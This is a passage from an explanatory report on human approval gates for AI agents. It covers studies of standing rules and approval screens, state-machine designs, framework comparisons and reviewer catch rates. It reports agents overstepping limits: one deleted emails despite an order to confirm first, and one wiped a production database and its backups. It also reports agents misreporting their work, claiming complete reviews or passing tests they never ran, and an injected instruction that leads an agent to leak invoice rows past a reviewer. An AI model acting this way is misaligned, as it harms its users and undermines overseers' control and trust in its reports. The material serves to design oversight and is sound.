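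The first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an automatic reviewer let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

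| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about two-fifths, but after statistical adjustment they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. The adjusted gap between standing rules and automatic review was 14.5 points, which was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The required actions nearly always went ahead in all three groups. The rules did not reliably save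 time, because writing them took about half a minute, which was most of the time saved by having fewer prompts.

The rules protected so little partly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 attempts at overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

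That approval rate accounts for the whole gap. If these participants had approved overreach prompts as rarely as the people who judged every action, only about 95 of the 245 attempts would have gone ahead instead of 148. The group would have blocked about 61%, slightly more than the group with no rules.

It is unclear why they approved so much more. They saw only the actions covered by their own ask rules, so the prompts were a selected sample, but the overall blocking rates count every attempt and show a similar gap. Haste is not an obvious explanation. They spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the group that approved everything, although that group's prompts included trivial ones such as searching the inbox. Choosing "ask me first" may have made people feel that they had already taken precautions. The experiment did not test this, but participants in all three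 groups reported feeling highly in control, regardless of what they had let through.

Participants' earlier answers help explain why so many chose "ask". Before the task, they said how they would want the assistant to handle two examples from each category. In 53 of the 114 cases that became ask rules, they had given the two examples different answers. The spending category, for example, covered both a ride they had requested and a lounge pass they had not, so "never" would have blocked the ride and "allow" would have let the assistant buy the pass. In another 51 cases they had answered "ask" to both examples, which suggests that they wanted to decide each time. For private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and no required action in that category, but participants could not have known that in advance.

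Yan suggests using repeated decisions to create narrower rules. After a user approves several messages to the same person, the system could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about new recipients. Another proposal is to show users how many prompts an "ask" rule is likely to produce before they choose it.

The study put no real money or data at stake, and the whole session took about 11 minutes, so it cannot show whether the savings from standing rules grow over months of use. Some of the overreach was fairly benign. Even among those asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, so a high approval rate does not always mean poor judgment. Yan assigned 19 of the 35 rule-writers to that group in a later round of recruitment, without randomisation, but the gap was 25 points when the analysis used only the participants assigned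 at random.

### How often to check reversible work

When an agent can redo its work, a person can check after several steps instead of approving each one beforehand. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out how many steps to leave between checks. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a trip and editing images. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said that checking every step would be more trouble than doing the job alone. When a result was wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

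For each possible position of the next check, the model adds the time the check takes to the expected time spent recovering from an error. Recovery means inspecting the steps since the last check, correcting the first wrong one and redoing everything after it. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the shortest expected total time. Each step can have its own error rate, so checks cluster around the unreliable steps. The model assumes that one wrong step spoils all the later ones and that the user always recognises a wrong result when checking.

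In the test, 48 people supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking video game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's schedule, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred the schedule. Extra checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent made an early error and about 2% when the error came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late.

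These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the extra checks, because the agent made a mistake in every trial in the comparison. When the agent makes no mistakes, a check partway through saves no rework. The participants in the main test also never tried confirming every step, so the result shows only that some checks along the way work better than a single check at the end.

A simplified version of the model shows what the best interval depends on. Here *c* is the time one check takes (not the catch rate), *p* is the chance that the agent gets a given step wrong, and *t* is the time to redo a step. If the user checks every *k* steps, each step bears *c*/*k* of the cost of checking. An error falls, on average, halfway through the interval, so about *k*/2 steps need redoing. Errors therefore add about *p* × *t* × *k*/2 per step, and the total is

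cost per step = *c*/*k* + *ptk*/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives −*c*/*k*² + *pt*/2 = 0, so the best interval is

*k* = √(2*c*/*pt*)

If a check takes 20 seconds and redoing a step takes 10, the best interval between checks is about 9 steps for an agent that gets 5% of steps wrong, and about 28 steps for one that gets 0.5% wrong. An agent with a tenth of the error rate therefore needs checking about a third as often. At the 5% error rate, checks and rework take about 4.5 seconds per step with a check every 9 steps, compared with about 20 seconds with a check every step. The developer needs only a rough estimate of the error rate, because an interval twice or half the ideal length increases the time spent on checks and rework by only a quarter.

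The formula leaves out the time spent finding the error. If the user takes five seconds to inspect each step before the faulty one, *t* effectively becomes 15 seconds, and the best interval at a 5% error rate falls from nine steps to about seven.

All of this holds only for actions that the agent can undo, because the only harm from a mistake included in the formula is the time needed to repeat some steps. Repeating steps would not restore the only copy of the customer records. The check also happens after the action, so with nine steps between checks, the agent could delete the snapshot at step three and the engineer would not find out until step nine. A very large value for *t* shortens the interval to a single step, but she would still be checking after the deletion.

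An irreversible action with serious consequences needs approval before it runs, however reliable the agent is. Zhou, Roy and colleagues suggest that future versions of their model add mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. On the full database server, the engineer could let the agent compress logs and rearrange files for nine steps at a time, while the harness held every snapshot deletion for approval.

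## Pausing, recording and executing an approved action

A gate that holds a deletion for approval needs more than an approve button, because the engineer may answer days later, after the server has restarted, a colleague has refused the request or the backups have changed. A developer can handle these cases by building the gate as a state machine, in which each proposal is always in exactly one of a few states and can move between them only in predefined ways.

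| State | What has happened | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has requested an action that the routing rules send to a person | Pending |
| Pending | The harness has saved the proposal and notified the engineer | Approved, edited, rejected or expired |
| Edited | The engineer has changed the action | A new proposal, which starts as pending |
| Approved | The engineer has agreed to this exact action | Executed or expired |
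| Rejected | The engineer has refused | Nothing |
| Expired | Time has run out, or the facts have changed | Nothing |
| Executed | The harness has run the action | Verified |
| Verified | The harness has checked the result | Nothing |

No path leads from pending to executed without passing through approved, so silence cannot cause a deletion. In outline, the program looks like this:

```
when a PROPOSED call needs approval:
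    save p: id, exact call, facts it relies on, deadline
    mark p PENDING and notify the reviewer

when the deadline passes and p is still PENDING:
    mark p EXPIRED

when the reviewer answers p:
    if p is not PENDING: ignore the answer
    if the answer is an edit:
        mark p EDITED and save the new call as a new proposal
    otherwise: mark p APPROVED or REJECTED

when p is APPROVED:
    if the approval is too old or the facts have changed:
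        mark p EXPIRED and stop
    claim p, or stop if another process already has
    run the saved call, with p's id as its key
    mark p EXECUTED
    if the result is the one approved: mark p VERIFIED
```

Suppose the agent asks to delete the 14 snapshots at five o'clock on a Friday. The harness saves the request as proposal 81, with a deadline of five o'clock on Monday. On Saturday the engineer removes the snapshot with the customer records from the list, so the harness marks proposal 81 as edited and saves the other 13 names as proposal 82. She approves proposal 82. The harness confirms that the approval is still valid, claims it and deletes the 13 snapshots. It lists the folder, finds that those 13 are gone and the fourteenth is still there, and marks proposal 82 as verified. If she had not looked at her messages until Tuesday, proposal 81 would have expired and all 14 snapshots would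 still be on the disk.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an executed action can differ from the approved one even when the tool reports success. The harness should therefore inspect the result before the agent relies on it.

### Enforcement outside the model

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to "confirm before acting". The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of messages. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Yue posted screenshots of herself ordering it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

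She later called this a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. She had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox before using it on her real one, where the instruction did not hold because the inbox was too large. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects", which occur when the history of a task outgrows what a model can take in. The software then replaces part of that history with a summary, which may leave out an instruction.

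The trial on the toy inbox showed only that the model followed the instruction that time. The instruction looked just like an approval gate, but no other software was holding back the deletions. Her orders to stop had the same weakness because they were also messages that the model had to act on.

A developer can put an enforced gate in a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools. Yan built one to apply standing rules to every tool call. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends placing checks next to the tool that has the side effect, because a check on an agent's input runs only for the first agent in a chain. If the operations agent passed the clean-up to a helper agent, the input check would not examine the helper's deletion.

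The agent must also have no other route to the tool. If it has the server's password, it can log in and delete the snapshots without going through the proxy. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a system in which the model writes a program that calls outside services. The program never receives the credentials for those services, and each call passes through software that can hold it for approval.

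### Waiting for days and running once

A proposal held only in a running program's memory is lost when the program restarts. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) therefore has the harness save the tool's name, its arguments and the risk assessment, and resume from the same point after approval. In this design, the agent receives an identifier for the pending request and can do other work until a decision arrives.

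OpenClaw's *Multi-surface operator approvals*, a design note that is partly a plan for future versions, describes a different approach. The program saves the approval record but keeps the command only in memory, because it may contain sensitive details. A restart cancels every pending request. This is safe, but the agent would have to propose the snapshot deletion again if the program restarted over the weekend.

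The same note deals with two people answering at once. Suppose the engineer approves the deletion on her phone while a colleague rejects it on a laptop. OpenClaw's database checks and updates the request in one indivisible step, changing its status only if it is still pending and its deadline has not passed. The first answer takes effect, and the second person learns that someone has already decided.

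Failures during execution are a harder problem because the agent may not know whether the action happened. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a payment request and loses the connection before the reply. If it tries again, it may pay twice. In their design, the harness uses up the approval before the action starts. The agent then can't reuse the approval after a crash, but the approved action may never happen.

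The harness still has to check what happened, for example by listing the folder to see whether the snapshots are gone. For a payment, it can attach an idempotency key, a unique label that the receiving service stores. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of paying again.

A second attempt to delete a file does nothing if the file is gone, but it can destroy a new file with the same name. Many backup programs reuse names. Suppose the harness deletes "monday.bak" and the backup job then creates a new file with that name. If a retry runs the old command, the company loses its latest backup.

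### The exact action, while the facts still hold

The engineer approved a list of 13 names, so the harness should run the call it saved with that list. If it only told the model to go ahead, the model would write the command again and might include the fourteenth snapshot. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for authorising agents' actions, proves a theorem that rules this out for systems built to its specification. In these systems, every protected call must use up an unused permit issued earlier in the same task for that exact operation and arguments.

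Tsipursky's *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* applies the same rule to purchases. In its example, an employee confirms a machinery order with a face scan. Two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. The scan still proves who she is, but she has not agreed to the new order, so the system should cancel the approval and ask again.

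The gate needs two time limits, one for how long a proposal may wait for an answer and one for how long the answer remains valid. Cloudflare's sample code allows seven days for the first. Tsipursky suggests five minutes for the second, so that permission for one payment does not last for hours. Deleting the snapshots can safely wait for days if the disk has room, but once the engineer approves the deletion, there is little reason to delay it.

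A recent approval can still be based on outdated information. Suppose the agent proposes on Friday to delete 13 old snapshots, while several newer backups are intact. A storage fault then damages all the newer backups over the weekend. On Monday the engineer reads Friday's proposal, which describes the snapshots as redundant, and approves it. One of those snapshots, from 3 May, is now the only good backup of the database. The harness is about to delete it anyway, because the list matches, the deadline has not passed and nobody has used the approval.

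To prevent this, the harness should save the facts that made the deletion safe and check them again immediately before it acts. Here, it must check that at least one backup outside the list has passed a restore test since the last fault. On Monday that check fails, so the harness marks the proposal as expired and reports why. LangChain, which develops the LangGraph framework, similarly advises reading the current price, stock level or policy again after a long pause, before making a change. Zhang and colleagues describe an application that approves marking an invoice as paid, but the supplier then goes onto a blocklist, which invalidates the approval.

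This is the hardest safeguard to get right, because somebody must decide in advance which facts matter. If the harness compared only the 3 May snapshot with its Friday version, it would find no difference, because only the other backups have changed, and it would delete the last backup. A developer could instead cancel the approval whenever anything on the server changes, but a busy server changes every second, so the engineer would have to keep approving the same deletion, which would use up the attention that the gate depends on.

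A small gap also remains between the check and the deletion. Some databases can combine the two in one transaction, so no other change comes between them. Where that isn't possible, the harness can at least run the check immediately before the deletion.

### Four current implementations

LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Cloudflare's Workflows and Amazon Bedrock Agents can all hold a tool call until a decision arrives, but they leave different parts of the state machine to the developer. LangGraph saves the agent's state and waits. In OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a run pauses and returns its state to the application, which can store the state as text and resume the run later. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a workflow can wait for months without keeping the agent running. Bedrock returns the proposed call with an identifier, and AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking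 action group function* specifies that the function runs if the user confirms and not if the user denies it.

| Framework | Answers the reviewer can give | If nobody answers | A point to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Approve, edit, reject, or reply in place of the tool | The agent keeps waiting | Some code runs again after the pause |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Approve or reject, for one call or for the rest of the run | The run stays paused until the application resumes it | A newer version of the agent may not fit the saved run |
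| Cloudflare Workflows | Approve or reject | The developer can set a timeout | The code must handle a missing answer |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Confirm or deny | The application must handle it | The application must build the approval screen |

Bedrock also has a setting called return of control, which hands the whole call to the application. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* explains that the application can accept, refuse or change the arguments. The setting applies to every action in a group, so a developer who wants it only for deletions can put deletions in a separate group. AWS considers both Bedrock methods better suited to cases where the user is also the approver. For a separate reviewer, it suggests its Step Functions service, which pauses a workflow until an approval application returns a token with the decision.

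The riskiest differences are in how an agent resumes after a pause. LangGraph restarts the current step from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If that step emails the team and then pauses for approval, the team gets the email twice. Cloudflare's Code Mode also reruns its program but reuses the recorded results of finished calls. If a repeated call has different arguments from the recorded one, the run ends with an error. The OpenAI kit continues from the point of interruption. For long waits, OpenAI recommends saving a version number with the run and keeping the old version of the kit installed.

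LangGraph's approval add-on can run a call that a reviewer has rejected. A developer can write a condition that determines which calls need approval, and the add-on tests it again when the agent resumes. Suppose the condition requires approval only during office hours. At 16:55 the agent asks to delete the snapshots, and at 17:05 the engineer rejects the request. The condition no longer applies, so the deletion runs anyway. LangChain warns of this behaviour and tells developers that the condition must give the same result both times.

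The OpenAI kit lets a reviewer approve a tool for the rest of the run. The reviewer then gets fewer prompts, but the approval is no longer limited to the exact arguments they reviewed. If the engineer chose this option when approving the deletion of 13 snapshots, the agent could later use the same tool to delete the fourteenth without asking.

### After a rejection, an edit or a timeout

An agent that is told only that its request failed may try the same thing again. OpenAI and LangChain both let the reviewer send the model a reason. For example, if the reviewer writes "Keep the 3 May snapshot", the agent can propose a corrected list of deletions.

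LangGraph's option to reply in place of the tool is for answering questions that the agent asks the user. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the model receives the reply as a successful result. An engineer who replied "no, leave them" this way would stop the deletion, but the agent might report that it had deleted the snapshots.

Rejecting an action does not reverse the ones before it. In Cloudflare's Code Mode, a rejection ends the run and leaves its earlier changes in place. The developer can request a rollback separately, but it reverses only the calls that someone has written a way to undo. If the agent had stopped the reporting service before asking to delete the snapshots, the engineer's refusal would save the snapshots but leave the service off.

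Frameworks either run an edited call immediately or treat it as a new proposal. LangGraph's add-on runs it immediately and adds a note telling the model that a reviewer replaced the original. This saves the engineer a second decision and is reasonable if she has authority over the final version. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because a model that gets an unexpected result may change its plan or run the tool again. For approvals that another system manages, LangChain recommends submitting a changed request as a new job, as the pseudocode above does. A new proposal takes longer, but it gets its own check of the facts and can go to a different approver.

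If a timeout counts as approval, the action goes ahead unless someone rejects it in time. OpenClaw's design note says some existing settings allow this and proposes ending it. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe action, which usually means blocking the operation. One Cloudflare code sample sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24 hours. Another stops with an error if no approval arrives within seven days. Cloudflare's introductory sample sets the same limit but omits that check, so a developer who copies it should test what happens when the limit passes.

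The harness must also record in the stored proposal that it timed out. In Quarkus' programming tutorial *Human-in-the-Loop Pattern*, a car rental company's software waits five minutes for permission to dispose of a valuable car, then treats silence as a rejection. But the code leaves the stored proposal marked as pending, so if a manager clicks "approve" an hour later, the database will record an approval even though the software has already acted on a rejection.

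### What an approval record proves

After a disputed deletion, the company will want to know who approved it. AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any referral to someone else. Tsipursky would also record which agent made the request, what authority it had and which version of the proposal the reviewer saw.

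A reliable record of this kind is good evidence that someone using the engineer's account approved a particular list at a particular time. Sample code often produces weaker evidence. In Cloudflare's example approval screen, the button sends the name "admin" no matter who clicks it. The definition of Cloudflare's example audit table also doesn't prevent a program with access from altering a row, although Cloudflare describes the table as immutable. A company that expects disputes needs a proper login and a log that the agent's software can add to but not change.

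Even a perfect log can't show that the engineer read the list. If she approved it two seconds after the notification, she probably didn't. An hour's delay doesn't prove that she did, because she may have been away from her desk. The log also can't show that the proposal was accurate, or that she had the time and knowledge to question it.

For the same reasons, her approval does not establish who was at fault. At a technology fair in Barcelona, the researcher Kate Crawford discussed Yue's lost emails and criticised "accountability laundering", in which companies blame an algorithm for their own failures. With an approval record, a company can instead blame the employee who clicked the button. In an international report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that responsibility for managing the risks of agents is spread across developers, organisations that deploy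 agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects.

Even if the engineer approved deleting the last good backup, the agent's developer may have left out the restore test, and the engineer's manager may have given her too many proposals to read. To judge her part, an investigator would need to know what was on her screen when she approved the deletion.

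## What the reviewer is shown

An approval screen can describe a proposed action accurately and still omit the reason to refuse it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the company's external auditor. An attacker has planted instructions in one supplier's note. The agent follows them and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it, but approving it sends the auditor the invoice rows the user meant to withhold.

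### Violations in the action and in its history

Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if the requested call alone reveals it, for example when the agent asks to send money to someone the user has ruled out. They call it cumulative if a reviewer can spot it only by connecting the call with earlier steps. Rules that match the text of a command can stop many local violations, but not the transfer of report.csv, because the same call would be fine if the file held only totals.

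Many reviewers look mainly at the text of the request too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 31.8% said they check the named file and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. These parts of the request look harmless in the auditor example.

Sometimes the agent's history doesn't reveal the danger either. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same call also wiped the backups, because the cloud provider's system allowed it. A reviewer who had read every step the agent took could still have missed the risk to the backups. Similarly, in the snapshot example, deleting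 the old customer records is dangerous only because no other backup contains them. A reviewer may therefore need facts about the systems the action will change, as well as about the call and the steps before it.

### Four screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the extra facts help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. After two practice rounds, each person approved or refused 12 proposals, half of which were violations. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

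The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. The second screen added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of every event. The fourth arranged the same facts around the decision. It quoted the user's restriction at the top, highlighted the relevant events and stated their combined consequence just above the buttons. In the invoice case, the screen stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether that broke the user's restriction.

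| | Plain prompt | Exact arguments | Full log | Combined consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate actions approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

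Showing the exact arguments reduced unsafe approvals the most for the time it added. Reviewers took about seven seconds longer than with the plain prompt, and unsafe approvals fell by almost 12 percentage points. The screen with the full log took another 15 seconds, and unsafe approvals fell by a further 11 points. But that screen also introduced the user's restriction, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. This matters to a designer because a one-line restriction takes far less time to read than a 12-step log.

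The last improvement is the least certain. People approved 29 of 120 violations with the consequence statement and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for task type, task length, trial order and differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement may have helped a lot or not at all. It did save about five seconds per decision compared with the log, though the interval for that estimate only just excluded zero.

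Reviewers did equally badly with both screens on violations that depended on how several steps were connected, approving 7 of 30 with each. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files, and they suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

The fuller screens also made people refuse more legitimate actions, which matters more when violations are rare. If the differences in the table carry over to the earlier invented week of 200 proposals, four of them dangerous, replacing the plain prompt with the consequence screen would stop about 1.2 more dangerous actions. It would also take the engineer about 56 more minutes and lead her to refuse about 11 more harmless actions. Using the consequence screen only for the 40 irreversible proposals, three of them dangerous, would stop about 0.9 more dangerous actions, take 11 more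 minutes and lead to two more mistaken refusals. The consequence screen is therefore a much better use of her time after routing has removed the reversible work.

These figures are probably optimistic. The volunteers knew that their only task was to judge proposals, and half the proposals were dangerous. Reviewers who rarely see a dangerous request may do much worse. In a test described by the software developer Simon Willison, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command inserted into their session. Hossain and colleagues also did not preregister their analysis, which they call exploratory.

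### Faster checking without better accuracy

A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did and why. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, an agent system that can operate a web browser, and mostly judged its answers to questions rather than proposals at an approval gate.

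In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and checked them with the system's ordinary trace of text, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, although the browser showed only two.

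The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace: a flowchart of the steps, a text with links to evidence, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The specification took the longest to check. Each format was used with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The flowchart drew the most attention to the agent's process but helped participants least in spotting mistakes in how the agent carried it out. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable.

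For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace, with links from each requirement to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this display and four with the ordinary one. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

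With so few people, even the time saving is uncertain. The rise in misplaced confidence is still worrying, because a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to look again. Green check marks may have contributed to this rise. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own trace, so the display showed a check mark beside any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the consequence statement than with the log. The tasks differed, but so did the reliability of the display, because every consequence statement in that experiment was true.

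### Why the facts should come from a recorder

An agent's account of its own work is often wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared 12 models' final reports on review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, with records of their tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent read no distinctive line from at least one of the files it had to review. In 80.4% of those runs, the report claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Nobody had told the agents to hide anything. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

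The problem also appears in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports from real coding sessions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" after reading and searching files but never running a test.

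These are reports on finished work, but the reason an agent gives for a proposal is often also a claim about what it has done. The operations agent might write that it has confirmed the newer backups are intact without having checked them. An engineer who relies on that statement is trusting the agent about the fact that makes the deletion safe. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62.6% of respondents doubted what agents said they were doing.

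A recorder avoids this dependence. It is software outside the model that logs each tool call, with its arguments and effects, as the harness runs it. Hossain and colleagues' recorder also tracks where files come from. If the agent reads items *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and then writes a file *z*, the recorder gives the new file all their sources:

L(*z*) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ L(*z*₂) ∪ … ∪ L(*z*ₖ)

Here L(*z*) is the set of sources that *z* descends from. The file report.csv stays linked to the raw invoices even if the agent describes it as a summary. The rule is deliberately cautious and keeps a source even if the agent copied nothing from it. But ancestry alone can't settle the auditor's case, because a proper table of totals also descends from the raw invoices. The software must also record which operation produced the file.

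A monitor then compares the likely effect of the proposed call with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In a test on 120 violations, it flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 harmless proposals. Cumulative violations were harder to detect, and it flagged 69 of 80. That number fell to 48 when the researchers removed the links between files and their sources, and to 51 when the record of events was incomplete.

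With a recorder, the reviewer therefore trusts the monitor instead of the agent, but the monitor also makes mistakes. If it misses a violation, the consequence statement will omit it, and the reviewer may not look for it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking every statement to the events behind it and indicating where evidence is missing. They have not yet tested whether reviewers notice a wrong statement.

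Many tasks also involve decisions that no file history captures, such as dropping incomplete records from an analysis. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a way to find them. Their program sorts a long record of the agent's work into related activities, without using a language model, and links each item to its source. A model then picks out decisions that a person should verify. Across eight models, this method usually improved both the choice of decisions and the evidence cited for them, compared with giving the model the original record.

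### What a good approval screen contains

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a fairly conventional list of contents for an approval screen: a plain-language summary, a colour showing whether the action is reversible, an expandable panel with the agent's reasons for the action, a notice of what happens if nobody answers, and buttons to approve, reject or modify. These are useful, but the list leaves out the user's original restriction and the combined effect of earlier steps. It also draws the explanation from the agent's reasoning. On such a screen, the request to send report.csv could still look like a routine message to the auditor.

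The evidence favours showing the reviewer the user's own instruction, the exact action and its consequence first, with links to the recorded events. The agent's reason can come last, labelled as unverified. Reviewers may not read a long account of its reasoning, since 42.1% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes skim or skip it because of time, fatigue or too much information.

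Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether the action can be undone, and how. Reviewers often can't tell this from the command alone. AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot* explains that a deleted snapshot goes to a recycle bin if it matches a retention rule someone has set up. Otherwise the same command deletes it immediately.

The screen should offer more than one way to refuse. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees rejected several requests, the agent stopped requesting approval and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. A single "reject" button doesn't distinguish "don't run this command" from "don't delete any backups".

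The history should also mark which earlier steps a person approved, so that the reviewer doesn't wrongly assume someone approved them all. In tests of commercial agents, *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that the Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking even when its setting was "Needs approval"; in one case, it created an email draft.

### The snapshot deletion, before and after

A plain prompt for the 14 snapshots might look like this:

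```
Run this command?

  delete-snapshots --list old-snapshots.txt

Agent's note: removes 14 old, redundant snapshots
and frees 420 GB.

[Approve]   [Reject]
```

The names are in a separate file, and the only statement about safety comes from the agent. The figure for disk space may be wrong too, because snapshots often share data. In AWS's example, a first snapshot holds 10 GiB and a second adds the 4 GiB that have changed since. Deleting the first frees only 4 GiB, because the second still uses the rest. The harness can get a better figure from the storage system. Debian's manual for the ZFS file system describes a "dry run" option that reports what a deletion would remove without deleting anything.

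Suppose that one snapshot on the list dates from 12 March, the day before the faulty upgrade, and that the other 13 are later. A fuller screen might look like this, with links to the evidence in square brackets:

```
DELETE 14 DATABASE SNAPSHOTS                  Proposal 81

In this example, the reviewer asked an agent to "Free disk space on the database server," and the agent proposes permanently deleting 14 snapshots dated 12 March to 24 May. The approval screen shows the original request and the proposed action, with a link to all the snapshot names. It warns that no backup from before the 13 March upgrade will remain and that the deletion can't be undone because no recycle bin is set up. The deletion would free 180 GB and leave five backups, dated 31 May to 4 June, the newest of which passed a restore test the same day the request was made. The screen links to the backup list, upgrade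 log, dry run and test log as evidence. It also shows that nobody has checked whether the five remaining backups hold every record in the 14 snapshots, and it marks the agent's reason, "Old, redundant snapshots," as unverified. If the reviewer doesn't answer by Monday at 17:00, the request expires and nothing is deleted.

[Approve all 14]          [Edit the list]
[Reject this deletion]    [Do not delete any backups]
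```

The harness can work out the consequence from the dates of the backups and the upgrade. It doesn't need a record that the upgrade was faulty, because the engineer can remember that when she sees the upgrade on the screen. She can then take the 12 March snapshot off the list. If the upgrade log weren't connected to the harness, she wouldn't get that reminder, but the "Not checked" line would still give her a reason to look before approving.

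Nobody has tested this screen. If reading times resembled those in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer would need about 30 seconds to read it, compared with 15 for the plain prompt. The extra time is worth spending on a deletion she can't undo, but not on every temporary file.

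## How often reviewers catch a bad proposal

In experiments, human reviewers have refused from about 14% to about 76% of the bad proposals they saw. The highest rate came from volunteers who used Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen and knew that their only job was to judge proposals. The lowest came from software testers who encountered one dangerous command during other work, which is closer to how an engineer uses an approval gate. Aviation researchers had found some of the reasons for low catch rates well before AI agents existed.

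### Pilots who had to consent

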